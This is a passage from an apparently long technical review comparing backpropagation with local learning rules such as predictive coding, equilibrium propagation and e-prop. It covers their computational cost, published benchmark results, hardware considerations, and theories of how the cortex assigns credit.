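Predictive coding's energy can serve as E. Its free state is easy to find because a single forward pass brings every prediction error to zero. In the two-weight network, where the output is now free to move too, a nudge of β = 0.1 shifts the output from 6 to 5.5 and the hidden value from 2 to 1.85. The estimated gradient is 1.5 for w1 and 0.93 for w2, compared with exact values of 3 and 2. With β = 0.001, the estimates improve to 2.97 and 1.98.

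Nudging the network both toward and away from the target is more accurate than nudging it only toward the target. With β = 0.01, nudging only toward the target gives 2.73 and 1.79. The centred scheme, which takes half the difference between a nudge toward the target and an equal one away from it, gives 3.03 and 2.03 because most of the error cancels. It needs two nudged states instead of one.

Equilibrium propagation therefore reproduces backpropagation's gradient if the network comes fully to rest and the nudge is vanishingly small. In practice, neither condition has to hold exactly. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, varied the size of the nudge, β, on a 5-layer network. Accuracy hardly changed for β between 0.0002 and 0.1, provided the network had at least four rounds to settle. If the nudge is too small,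 rounding errors swamp it.

### Counting the operations

As in the scaling-law calculations, a backpropagation step takes six operations per weight, two each for the forward pass, the returning errors and the weight change. A settling step takes four, because every layer computes a new prediction and sends an error back. The weight change at the end takes two. A network that settles for T steps therefore costs

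(4T + 2) / 6

times as much as backpropagation. With one settling step the two cost the same. With 20, settling costs about 14 times as much.

The formula assumes that the initial forward pass also serves as the first round of predictions, and that the weight change uses the errors from the last round. Recomputing those errors would add a third of a backpropagation step. The formula also leaves out the arithmetic inside each unit, which is small when units have many connections, and assumes that both rules need the same number of weight changes.

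When all layers update at once, the output error moves back only one layer per step, as in the earlier example, so a network with L layers needs about L settling steps before its first layer learns anything. The minimum computation is therefore about that of 2L/3 backpropagation steps, or 7 for 10 layers and 67 for 100. A program that skipped the layers the error had not reached yet could save up to about half of this.

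Measured training times roughly agree with the formula. Kerjan and colleagues trained a 10-layer convolutional network on full ImageNet on a single graphics chip. Backpropagation took 36 hours. Equilibrium propagation took 10 days with 10 settling steps per batch and 18 days with 20. These times are 6.7 and 12 times as long as backpropagation's, compared with 7 and 14 from the formula.

Innocenti and colleagues cite a much more favourable estimate of running time, in which predictive coding is about as fast as backpropagation on graphics chips when the number of settling steps equals the network's depth. In predictive coding all layers can settle at once, while backpropagation works through them in order, so a machine with idle capacity may finish both in similar time even though predictive coding does many times more arithmetic.

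### Stopping before the network has settled

An error signal can reach the first layer before the network has settled. Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025) showed in *ePC* that the first error signal to reach a layer has been multiplied by the settling step size once for every layer it crossed. Researchers usually keep that step size between 0.01 and 0.1, because larger steps make the simulation unstable. Even at 0.1, only a ten-billionth of the signal remains ten layers below the output, which is too small to change an activity of ordinary size in standard 32-bit arithmetic. In an untrained 64-layer network, Mohammadi and Ororbia found that after 10,000 steps the error was 0.28 in the layer next to the output and about 10⁻¹³ in layer 30.

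Published predictive coding experiments commonly use one or two settling steps per layer, so a 20-layer network gets 20 to 40. In a March 2026 blog post, *What most people call Predictive Coding isn't actually Predictive Coding*, Cédric Goemaere found that a linear network of that depth needs more than 10,000 steps to settle, and a nonlinear one well over 100,000. Exact settling would therefore take the nonlinear network over 1,000 times more steps than most papers allow. By the formula, 100,000 settling steps take about 67,000 times as much computation as a backpropagation step.

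Goemaere calls the shortened procedure pseudo-predictive coding. He considers it a valid learning algorithm, but says that its difference from true predictive coding depends on nearly every setting and is impractical to measure. He also argues that it loses the property that made predictive coding attractive, since something outside the network has to halt all the neurons at the same moment. His rule of thumb is that a procedure with fewer steps than the cube of the number of layers is pseudo-predictive coding.

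The rule is rough, as he admits. For 20 layers it gives 8,000 steps, far below his own figure for nonlinear networks. For Kerjan and colleagues' 10-layer network it gives 1,000, which is far too many, since the network's energy levelled off after 10. They updated the even-numbered layers and then the odd-numbered ones, which moves an error across two layers per round and let them use a step size of 1, so the signal doesn't weaken. The small nudge also keeps the resting state close to the forward pass. The critique applies most clearly to networks that update all their layers at once, in small steps, as they settle toward a fixed target. Most predictive coding experiments have worked this way.

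Goemaere and colleagues' own remedy, ePC, finds the same resting state faster by adjusting the prediction errors directly. Each step runs a forward pass with the current errors added in, then uses automatic differentiation to compute how the errors in all layers should change at once. A step still takes four operations per weight, but signals no longer need many steps to travel through the layers. On a 20-layer linear network, ePC settled over 100 times faster. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it reached 69.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for backpropagation and 16% for ordinary predictive coding. However, each settling step now contains a backward pass like the one predictive coding was meant to replace, so a brain couldn't run ePC, even though ePC can simulate a brain-like rule efficiently.

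### Deeper networks and bigger tasks

Other researchers have kept the settling loop local or nearly local and tried to get errors through it intact. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) found that layers near the output carried several orders of magnitude more energy than early ones. They briefly boosted each layer when the error first reached it, by just enough to cancel the weakening from the step size. They also computed each weight change from the difference between a layer's settled activity and its original prediction, rather than its current prediction. A 15-layer convolutional network then reached 53.0% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, against 53.2% for backpropagation and 23% for ordinary predictive coding. They concede that storing the original predictions makes the method less biologically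 plausible.

Mohammadi and Ororbia added fixed, random connections, which they call error highways, directly from the output to the hidden layers. Direct feedback alignment uses similar connections, but error highways act on the activities at every settling step, not on the weight update. In their networks, which have 128 units per layer and ten outputs, a highway to every layer adds only about 4% to the arithmetic of a settling step. With 32 layers, putting a highway on only every fourth layer lowered MNIST accuracy from 95.6% to 93.1%.

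Mohammadi and Ororbia deliberately left out skip connections, the forward shortcuts that let a signal bypass layers. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* had already described stable training of networks with more than 100 layers on simple tasks, but with skip connections. Mohammadi and Ororbia suspect that the signal in those networks mostly bypassed layers that had hardly learned.

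The table gives accuracies on the first guess, with costs from the formula.

| Method | Network and task | Settling steps | Operations (backpropagation = 1) | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain predictive coding | 16 layers, MNIST | 96 | about 64 | 35.5% | 97.7% |
| Error highways | 16 layers, MNIST | 96 | about 64 | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Error highways | 128 layers, MNIST | 384 | about 256 | 95.8% | 95.0% |
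| Boosted errors (Qi and colleagues) | 15 layers, Tiny ImageNet | at least 15 | at least 10 | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Equilibrium propagation, one nudge | 10 layers, ImageNet | 10 | about 7 | 65.3% | 67.7% |
| Equilibrium propagation, centred | 10 layers, ImageNet | 20 | about 14 | 66.2% | 67.7% |

The ImageNet rows matter most, because *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* had found no full ImageNet result for either rule. The largest earlier tests of equilibrium propagation had used ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Kerjan and colleagues' network scored 1.5 percentage points below backpropagation. The Kolen-Pollack rule comes about as close on a different network, but it needs only about 1.3 times as many operations as backpropagation.

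Kerjan and colleagues used predictive coding's energy partly to test the learning rule separately from the physical systems it is meant for. Since the rule did well, they suspect that poor results in simulations of those systems come mostly from the systems themselves. They don't know whether a machine could implement this energy efficiently.

Seely and Gould tried to make settling faster by giving each layer a second variable, which accumulates the layer's prediction error over time and pushes back on the activity. In the two-weight network, the hidden value dips and then returns to its starting value of 2, while the accumulated variable converges to −3, which is backpropagation's error for that unit with the sign reversed. In ordinary predictive coding, errors spread through the layers like heat along a rod. With the extra variable, they travel more like a wave and end up evenly distributed.

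With two settling steps per layer, their method matched backpropagation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, at every width and depth from 8 to 128. At 128 layers, that takes 256 steps and about 171 times as many operations as backpropagation. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, it performed better than ordinary predictive coding but worse than backpropagation.

All of these methods keep the layers in a single line. Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026), in *SpatialPC*, rearranged the connections instead. They proved that if units sit at a fixed density in d dimensions and communicate only with nearby units, any local learning rule needs a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as the d-th root of the number of units. The delay therefore grows with the full length of a line, where d is 1, but on a flat sheet it can grow with only the square root of the number of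 units. They folded a long chain of computations onto a grid and added links between adjacent folds, which put every state in a chain of 65,536 within 258 links of the output.

Their trained networks were much smaller. A chain of 256 states, with 32 rounds of communication, reached 97.6% on MNIST and 88.1% on Fashion-MNIST, matching a 128-layer network trained by backpropagation. Its gradients had alignments of 0.93 and 0.97 with those of the same network after full settling. The links between folds also carry activity forward, partly like skip connections, so the network is effectively shallower than its chain length suggests. Still, cortex is a folded sheet with mostly short connections, and the result shows that in a network with brain-like wiring, errors need not travel back through every step of a long computation.

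### Less interference between memories

The case for letting a network settle first, despite these drawbacks, rests largely on a 2024 paper in *Nature Neuroscience* by Yuhang Song and colleagues, *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*. In what they call prospective configuration, the network first finds the activity it should have after learning, and its weights then change to make that activity permanent. They argue that this protects what the network has already learned.

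In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. Suppose one hidden unit links the sight to both expectations and all three weights are 1, so both predictions are 1. The target for the sound is now 0, and the target for the smell is still 1.

Backpropagation lowers the weight from sight to the hidden unit and the weight from the hidden unit to sound. It leaves the smell weight alone because the smell prediction was right. With a step size of 0.1, the sound prediction falls to 0.81, but the smell prediction also falls, to 0.90, because it depends on the same hidden unit.

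In predictive coding, the hidden value first settles from 1 to 2/3. The smell prediction is then too low, so its weight goes up. With a step size that brings the sound prediction to the same 0.81, the smell prediction falls only to 0.97, so the interference is a third as large as with backpropagation.

Predictive coding should therefore gain most when examples arrive one at a time or when tasks follow one another. Goemaere and colleagues cite Song and colleagues' experiments as evidence that it is better at online learning, where a network learns from each example as it arrives, and at continual learning, where it must learn new tasks without losing old ones. Song and colleagues also matched the principle of settling before learning to the behaviour of people and rats in learning experiments. Other work found that predictive coding can learn in fewer weight changes. *Towards Scaling Deep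 Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* explains this by showing that settling uses information about the loss's curvature, as Newton's method does, although each weight still changes by a local rule.

A network that settles before it learns uses fewer operations overall only if it needs few enough weight updates to make up for the settling steps. With 20 settling steps, predictive coding would have to learn in about a fourteenth as many updates as backpropagation to use the same number of operations. Even if it took more operations, settling could still benefit a learner with few examples and spare computation, as Hinton takes the brain to be.

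The evidence of faster learning is mixed, and the same thesis notes that researchers have not consistently observed the claimed advantages. Innocenti and colleagues examined the clearest case, saddle points, where the loss is nearly flat but not at its lowest and gradient descent can stall. Settling makes many of these easier to escape, and predictive coding learned much faster than backpropagation in networks that were deeper than they were wide and started from small weights. But with the usual way of setting initial weights, the outputs of such networks blow up during training as the width grows, and activity tends to vanish or explode with depth. Skip connections fix the depth problem but also remove the saddle that gave predictive coding its advantage. Song and colleagues' results on interference don't depend on saddle points, so this finding doesn't undermine them, but they come mostly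 from small networks.

### Does physics settle for free?

Defenders of settling reply that the operation count comes from simulating it on a digital computer. A physical system relaxes into its resting state without computing it. Goemaere and colleagues write that settling would be nearly instantaneous at any depth in brain-like hardware, though no such hardware exists yet for predictive coding.

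A physical system still takes time, and the time grows with depth. Consider a chain in which each layer is a single unit, every weight is 1, and the input and the target are fixed at the two ends. Each unit approaches its balance point with a time constant, the time in which a unit on its own would close about 63% of the gap. For a chain of L layers, the slowest part of the disturbance shrinks at a rate of 4 · sin²(90°/L) per time constant. For a long chain this means that settling time grows with the square of the depth. Neurons in the cortex have time constants of very roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds. Taking 10, the time needed to get within 1% of rest is:

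| Layers | Time constants | Time for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | about 50 ms |
| 6 | 17 | about 170 ms |
| 10 | 47 | about 470 ms |
| 20 | 187 | about 1.9 seconds |

Suppose the cortex has about 200 milliseconds to learn from each glimpse, a little less than the eyes usually rest between movements. A six-layer chain can settle in that time, but a ten-layer chain can't. If the time constant were 20 milliseconds, even six layers would need about 340 milliseconds. An electronic circuit with a time constant of 10 nanoseconds would settle the 20-layer chain in about two microseconds. So the reply works well for fast circuits, but for neurons it works only if the chain is short.

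This chain is a crude model. Real circuits have many units per layer and shortcuts between areas, and the wave-like dynamics of Seely and Gould and the folded layout of Prada and colleagues would shorten the settling time. The brain could also learn from a partly settled state. Goemaere objects that stopping early needs an outside clock, but the arrival of the next glimpse could serve as one.

Neurons keep sending signals across synapses throughout the 200 milliseconds, so any estimate of brain computation that counts those signals already includes settling. Because the brain settles physically, it avoids only the overhead of simulating a continuous process in thousands of tiny steps.

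### Closer to backpropagation, further from an advantage

The engineering successes are in tension with the biological argument, because they came from making the networks behave more like backpropagation. Goemaere and colleagues consistently got their best results with settings that made predictive coding approximate backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues got their strongest results with small nudges, for which the rule's gradient approaches backpropagation's. Replacing the nudge with an output pushed directly toward the target did worse on the harder images. Qi and colleagues' boost has a similar effect. In the two-weight network, it moves the hidden unit by −3 on the first step, exactly the error backpropagation would send.

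A rule that computes the same gradient as backpropagation will learn the same things from the same examples. It may be easier to build in a brain or an analog chip, but it can't explain why a brain would learn more from each example. When Seely and Gould's method settles fully, its activities return to the forward pass and prospective configuration is lost. When they let the accumulated error leak away at a moderate rate, the network recovered much of the prospective configuration and kept most of its alignment with backpropagation.

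Width makes the problem worse for brains. A cortical neuron receives 5,000 to 10,000 synapses, and Innocenti and colleagues compare this with the cortex's six layers to argue that the brain is far wider than it is deep. If their result carries over, with a depth-to-width ratio of around a thousandth, a cortex running predictive coding would follow a gradient very close to backpropagation's. In the bear example, thousands of hidden units would share the correction, so each would shift only slightly. The smell prediction would barely move while the network settled, and the smell weights would have almost no error to compensate for. Settling protects against interference only when it changes the activity a lot, which it does not do in a wide network with stable scaling.

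## Does backpropagation's lead depend on the hardware and on how data arrive?

Most experiments so far have run on graphics chips and used fixed sets of examples that researchers could shuffle and repeat. Both conditions suit backpropagation, and neither applies to a brain. A fairer test might narrow the gap between backpropagation and local learning rules, although some comparisons already make the local rules look better than they are.

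### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Backpropagation is a good candidate because it consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which graphics chips do very fast. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* points out that the same chips handle sparse, unsynchronised local updates poorly. Predictive coding is at a further disadvantage because the chip has to simulate the process by which its activity settles.

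Neurons in the human cortex typically fire about three times a second, and simulations usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so a synapse receives a signal only about once in 3,000 steps. A program that updates every synapse at every step therefore wastes almost all of that computation. In *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025) rewrote e-prop, a local learning rule for networks that carry activity from one moment to the next, so that a synapse updates only when a spike reaches it. The new version learned as well as the old one, and its running time scaled well up to 2 million neurons.

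Baronig, Bahariasl and colleagues (2025) adapted e-prop to graphics chips in *A Scalable Hybrid Training Approach for Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks*. Their version, HYPR, makes the same weight changes as ordinary e-prop but computes many time steps in parallel. In a network with about a million weights, it ran up to 108 times faster. Running time is therefore a poor guide to how good a learning rule is.

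Counting operations avoids this problem, and backpropagation still led in most of the earlier counts. But hardware also influences which networks researchers design, and new learning rules usually have to use networks that researchers have refined for backpropagation. Hooker argues that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to explore other approaches. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that specialisation can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already work.

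### Comparisons that flatter local rules

Other testing habits favour the local rules. Most tests use small tasks, and on handwritten digits even crude rules come close to backpropagation. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of learning rules for spiking networks, reports that researchers usually test a new rule in their own program, with their own data, network and tuning. This makes it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the rule.

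A weak baseline for backpropagation can also hide its lead. With one type of neuron, HYPR recognised 85.3% of spoken digits, and Baronig and colleagues got 85.6% from backpropagation. But an earlier study had reported 90.4% for backpropagation with that neuron, a result Baronig's group could not reproduce. The group mainly wanted to compare the two rules under the same conditions, and HYPR might also have done better in the earlier setup.

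Some supposedly local rules still rely partly on backpropagation. *NeuroTrain* lists nine rules that avoid backpropagation through time, but six of them still use ordinary backpropagation through the layers at each time step. The tests of direct feedback alignment in language models also used backpropagation within each Transformer block.

*NeuroTrain* also provides a shared program that tests each rule on the same data, with ten rounds of tuning per experiment. Its first results cover only small networks trained for 20 passes through the data. For e-prop, the program used a single recurrent layer of 512 units in place of every network with several hidden layers, so some of the differences in accuracy may come from the network rather than the rule.

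### Assigning credit across time

Credit assignment is harder when a network must retain information over time. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so an error may result from a weight's effect many steps earlier. Engineers usually train such networks with backpropagation through time (BPTT), which stores the activity at every step, treats the steps as layers of a deep network, and sends the error backward from the last step to the first.

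For example, a single unit might multiply its previous activity by a weight w = 2 and add its input. If the input is 1 at the first step and 0 afterward, the activity is 1, then 2, then 4. If the target at the third step is 3, the error is 1. BPTT first multiplies this error by the activity at step two, which gives 2. It then passes the error back through w, which doubles it, and multiplies the result by the activity at step one, which gives another 2. The gradient is 2 + 2 = 4.

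Real-time recurrent learning (RTRL), which Williams and Zipser introduced in 1989, gets the same answer without going backward. It keeps a running number M, the rate at which the current activity would change if w changed:

M_t = h_(t−1) + w · M_(t−1)

Here h is the unit's activity. M is 0 at the first step, 1 at the second and 2 + 2 · 1 = 4 at the third. Multiplying this last value by the error gives 4 again. The unit can discard its past activity, because M already contains everything that matters about it.

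The difficulty is the size of M, which needs an entry for every pair of unit and weight. A network of H units that all connect to one another has H² weights, so M has H³ entries, and updating them takes about H⁴ multiplications per step. *Convergence Analysis of Real-time Recurrent Learning (RTRL)* (2025) therefore compares RTRL with a shortened form of BPTT only on small models.

In 2020, Guillaume Bellec and colleagues introduced a less demanding approximation called eligibility propagation, or e-prop. Each synapse keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of how its recent signals have affected the receiving neuron. The weight change is the trace multiplied by a learning signal, which measures how the neuron's activity affects the error at that moment. E-prop tracks a weight's influence through the receiving neuron's own memory but leaves out any influence that passes through other neurons.

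Suppose neuron A keeps half of its activity from one step to the next. A excites neuron B with a strength of 2, and B excites A with a strength of 1. If an input raises A's activity by 1 at the first step, A retains 0.25 of this at the third step and receives another 2 through B. The true effect is 2.25, but e-prop counts only the 0.25. If B instead inhibited A with a strength of −1, the true effect would be −1.75, and e-prop would change the input's weight in the wrong direction.

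*Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks* (Millidge, 2025) compares how computing requirements grow. The example in the table has 1,000 units and 10,000 one-millisecond steps, or ten seconds of activity, and leaves out constant factors.

| Method | Memory | Arithmetic per step | Numbers stored in the example | Total operations in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPTT | O(H · T) | O(H²) | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
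| RTRL | O(H³) | O(H⁴) | 10⁹ | 10¹⁶ |
| E-prop | O(H²) | O(H²) | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ |

RTRL needs a million times as much arithmetic as BPTT here, and it would save memory only on sequences longer than a million steps. E-prop takes about as much arithmetic as BPTT and needs less memory once the sequence has more steps than the network has units. Its constant factor is larger if neurons have several internal variables, because each synapse then needs several traces.

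### How far e-prop lags

Baronig and colleagues compared HYPR with BPTT on networks of spiking neurons whose internal state oscillates. In the last three tasks, the network receives a picture one pixel at a time. In Pathfinder, it must decide whether a line connects two points, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | E-prop (as HYPR) | BPTT |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Heart recordings | 83.7% | 85.8% |
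| Handwritten digits, pixel by pixel | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | 57.9% | 63.9% |
| Pathfinder, easier version | 65.5% | 85.1% |

The gap between e-prop and BPTT is small on the easier tasks and large on Pathfinder, where e-prop beat chance by less than half as much as BPTT did. Although e-prop ignores the indirect effects of recurrent connections, the networks still learned to use these connections. Without them, e-prop's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 49.5%.

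The gap between e-prop and BPTT depended heavily on the type of neuron. On handwritten digits, e-prop scored 15 points below BPTT with an older type that e-prop's inventors had used, but only 3 points below with the oscillating type. This is some of the best evidence that comparisons can be unfair to local rules, because switching to a neuron that suits e-prop removed most of its disadvantage. Oscillating neurons keep more information about timing in their own state, which is the part of the history that e-prop tracks.

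*Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (Potter and Rhodes, 2026) combines RTRL with predictive coding, which handles credit between layers. In the model's recurrent layer, each unit feeds back only onto itself, so a weight has no indirect effects through other units. This makes RTRL practical to compute, and e-prop would leave nothing out. On Wikipedia text, the model needed 1.865 bits per character, compared with 1.864 for BPTT. On translation from English to French, it scored 20.23 on a standard measure, compared with 20.29 for BPTT. Both rules trained the same fairly simple design, so the results don't show how the method would compare with a large Transformer. The method also applied weight changes only at the end of each sequence.

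E-prop did as well as BPTT on a robot control task. Atwi, Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network*, trained networks of 512 spiking neurons to imitate an expert controller that keeps a humanoid robot walking. In simulation, the e-prop network stayed upright throughout every ten-second test, and the BPTT network stayed upright for 98% of the time on average. A network trained with a rule that sent one reward signal to all synapses stayed upright for only 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a network whose recurrent connections stayed fixed. On the real robot, the e-prop network fell within nine seconds in every trial, and the BPTT network did no better.

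The task was easy in one respect, because the expert supplied the correct action every 20 milliseconds. E-prop's changes to the recurrent weights had an alignment of 0.99 with BPTT's, so the indirect effects hardly mattered. Atwi and colleagues note that they tested how credit reaches the right neuron, not how it is assigned across a long delay. Their learning signals also use the strengths of each neuron's connections to the output, so the weight transport problem remains.

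Brains probably have sparser feedback than that. In *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment*, Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026) kept only 10% of possible feedback connections. This left most neurons without a learning signal of their own, and e-prop learned worse. When they let the signal spread to neighbouring neurons, as some chemical signals do in the brain, the gap with BPTT narrowed on three tasks but did not close. Two of those tasks gave feedback only at the end.

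Nobody knows how e-prop would perform on large tasks. Millidge worked out how to extend it to networks with many layers but ran no experiments, and he considers its performance on language and long-context recall an open question. His version also needs a separate set of traces for every group of weights, which becomes unmanageable in deep networks.

### One experience at a time

Machines also usually receive data differently from animals. Engineers shuffle the data, average the gradient over many examples and go through the collection repeatedly. An animal has each experience once, in order, and consecutive moments resemble each other.

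Learning from a changing stream of data is hard even with exact gradients. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) compared two ways of training a network on such a stream. A network that could store and revisit past samples reached the best possible performance after about 250 samples, while one that used each sample only once needed nearly ten times as many. The first network learned more per example, but not necessarily more per operation. If it went through its samples more than about ten times, it used more arithmetic than the second.

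Local rules don't automatically cope better than backpropagation when the mix of data changes over time. *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) explains that a network that sees all of one category and then all of another overfits to the second and forgets the first. This happens with SGD and with local rules that strengthen synapses between neurons that are active together, because both rely on the mix of data staying the same. Synapses may have other ways of protecting old memories.

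There are two reasons to expect a smaller gap when data arrive as an ordered stream. The learner may need small steps to avoid overfitting to the latest examples, and an exact gradient helps less when steps are small. Settling may also take less computation. *Efficient Online Learning with Predictive Coding Networks* (2025) points out that consecutive video frames are similar, so a network can start from the activity it settled into on the last frame.

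The most direct test favours local plasticity, with qualifications. *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes several challenges of training neural networks* (2024) reports on networks that changed their weights after every example. The researchers combined errors sent back from the output with Oja's rule, which strengthens synapses between neurons that are active together and keeps the weights from growing without limit. They also used a computer search to find good combinations of plasticity rules. Some of these combinations did better than backpropagation when data were scarce and the usual engineering tricks were absent. But backpropagation is weaker without those tricks, and the combinations still relied on errors sent back from the output.

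Other work described as online is further from an animal's situation. *Lonic* (2026), a chip design for local learning, processes one example at a time but goes through the data 100 times. Even e-prop, as Millidge notes, normally waits until the end of an episode to change the weights, because its traces would otherwise be partly based on outdated weights. A decisive experiment would train each rule with one pass through an ordered stream, tune each separately and count the operations. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on a large task.

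### Mortal computation

Machines might learn with far less energy if they didn't have to be exact. Hinton calls one version of this idea mortal computation. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer the gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, summarises it as analog hardware that learns in place and that nobody can copy exactly. The learned weights depend on the quirks of one particular chip, so the knowledge is lost when the chip fails. Passing it on requires training a new chip to imitate the old one's outputs, including its mistakes.

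The energy argument is partly about moving data. *Lonic* assumes 5.7 picojoules for each bit moved to or from a separate memory chip, or about 180 for a 32-bit number, while the arithmetic takes a few picojoules or less. An analog array can store each weight as the conductance of a memristor, a component whose resistance can be changed. The current through the memristor is the applied voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up. The array therefore multiplies and adds without moving the weights.

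Backpropagation is hard to use on a chip whose components all differ slightly, because it requires an exact model of what the forward pass computed. The calculated gradient is correct for an idealised chip rather than the real one. A rule that uses only measurements from the real components avoids this error, which would be a reason to accept it even if it learns less per operation.

One commenter on the post objected that the ability to copy a trained model is worth more than the savings, unless analog chips cost several orders of magnitude less. The gears to ascension replied that computing inside the memory probably provides most of the benefit, and that this doesn't require making trained models impossible to copy. Hinton later came to see copying as a decisive advantage of digital machines.

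### Learning on the chip

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's sparse, spiking communication, but they seldom do all of their own learning. In *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), for example, the chip runs the network while an ordinary computer computes the weight changes. *All On-Board* (2026) puts both the learning and a simulated pole-balancing task on a chip, and describes fully on-chip learning as a gap in the field.

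Backpropagation can run on this hardware too. Potter and Rhodes describe an implementation by Renner and colleagues that runs exact backpropagation entirely on Loihi, Intel's neuromorphic chip. It needed a separate pathway for errors, extra groups of neurons to preserve activity until the weights changed, and a control circuit to coordinate the stages. A local rule could do without this extra machinery.

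The energy figures for learning are mostly estimates. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) compares backpropagation on real memristors with two rules that use only forward passes. The researchers calculated the energy of weight updates from the pulses they applied. They estimated the energy for the rest of a realistic chip by counting multiplications and applying the efficiency of a different, more advanced chip. *Lonic*'s area and power figures come from a computer model of the chip.

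The clearest energy savings are in networks that have finished learning. *NeuroTrain* describes a robot controller that used about a hundredth as much energy on Loihi as on a graphics chip, but a conventional network had supplied its gradients during training. If the same saving applied to learning, even a rule that needed 14 times as many operations as backpropagation, as equilibrium propagation did on ImageNet, would learn about seven times as much per joule as backpropagation on a graphics chip.

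## What do experiments on brains show about how they assign credit?

Researchers designed most brain-like learning rules by starting with backpropagation and changing whatever a brain couldn't do. Neuroscientists can also start with the brain and look for the signals that a learning rule would need. The cortex has plenty of feedback connections, but it is hard to see how they could carry the error signals that backpropagation strictly requires. *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) suggested that feedback instead changes the activity of the neurons it reaches, and that synapses learn from differences in that activity, which the synapses could measure locally.

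In equilibrium propagation, weight changes depend on the difference between the network's free state and its nudged state. To test this idea in an animal, an experimenter has to know which difference to look for, and theories of cortical learning conflict on this.

### Where the error could be

Most of these theories concern pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Their basal dendrites branch out near the cell body. A long apical dendrite rises toward the surface of the cortex and ends in a tuft of branches that receives much of the feedback from other areas.

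| Account | Where the error is | What an experimenter should find |
|---|---|---|
| Error neurons | In the firing of separate neurons that subtract a prediction from what actually happened | Cells that signal only mismatches, with their own pathways |
| Dendritic errors | In the apical dendrites of ordinary neurons | Opposite dendritic signals in neurons that should become more active and neurons that should become less active |
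| Differences over time | In the change in each neuron's activity between a prediction and an outcome | Synapses that respond to rises and falls in activity rather than to its level |
| Broadcast reward | In a chemical such as dopamine that reaches many neurons at once | The same signal in all of them |

The accounts can be combined. For example, a broadcast chemical could control when neurons learn, while dendritic signals control the direction in which each neuron changes. But a brain with only the broadcast signal would have to learn by trial and error.

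### O'Reilly's case for differences over time

Randall O'Reilly has developed the most detailed version of the idea that errors are differences over time. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) sets three criteria for a theory of the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex. The theory must approximate a general learning algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, run on circuits that anatomists have already found, and explain the chemistry by which synapses carry out the algorithm. He argues that only his own theory meets all three, a conclusion he calls "deliberately provocative".

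In this theory, the thalamus supplies both the prediction and the outcome. Neurons in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus connected to the back of the cortex, receive many inputs of ordinary strength from higher cortical areas, which together produce a prediction. They also receive a few very strong inputs from lower areas. These inputs fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent, and each burst overrides the prediction with what actually happened. The pulvinar sends the prediction and then the outcome back to the cortex, without subtracting one from the other. Two-way connections in the cortex spread the change from area to area, and each synapse learns from the change that reaches it.

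The two-weight network shows how this could assign credit. Suppose the outcome lowers the output unit's activity by 1, and a return connection of strength 0.3 links the output unit to the hidden unit. The hidden unit's activity then falls by 0.3. Its input is still 1, so w1 changes in proportion to 1 · (−0.3) = −0.3. Backpropagation's change would be proportional to −3, so w1 moves in the right direction. With a return connection of −0.3, it would move in the wrong one. The weight transport problem therefore remains, because the theory still needs return connections that roughly match the forward ones.

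O'Reilly mainly argues against Hebbian learning, in which a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Many neuroscientists favour it because experiments show that a little calcium entering a synapse weakens it and a lot strengthens it, and the amount of calcium reflects joint activity. O'Reilly accepts these data but calls the rule "essentially a non-starter" for explaining how the cortex learns, because each synapse changes according to which neurons tend to be active together, and nothing coordinates the changes in different layers to reduce an error at the output. He also rejects a popular variant in which the order of two spikes determines whether a synapse strengthens. Experimenters found that pattern using isolated pairs of spikes, with a second between pairs, and it doesn't generally hold when neurons fire in more realistic patterns.

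He objects to error neurons for two reasons. Neurons in the cortex are so densely interconnected that strictly separate channels for predictions, outcomes and errors seem unlikely. And in the standard form of predictive coding, only errors travel upward beyond the first layer, but recordings show that higher areas represent the stimulus itself.

The first criterion is the weakest part of O'Reilly's argument. He infers that the brain approximates backpropagation because nothing else has worked as well in machines, which assumes that evolution found the same solution as engineers. The argument therefore does little to show whether brains learn as well as machines. Direct feedback alignment also approximates the gradient, but it fell further behind backpropagation as language models grew, so approximating the gradient doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will scale. O'Reilly's simulations have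 learned a range of cognitive tasks with spiking neurons, but those tasks are a much easier test than learning language from billions of words.

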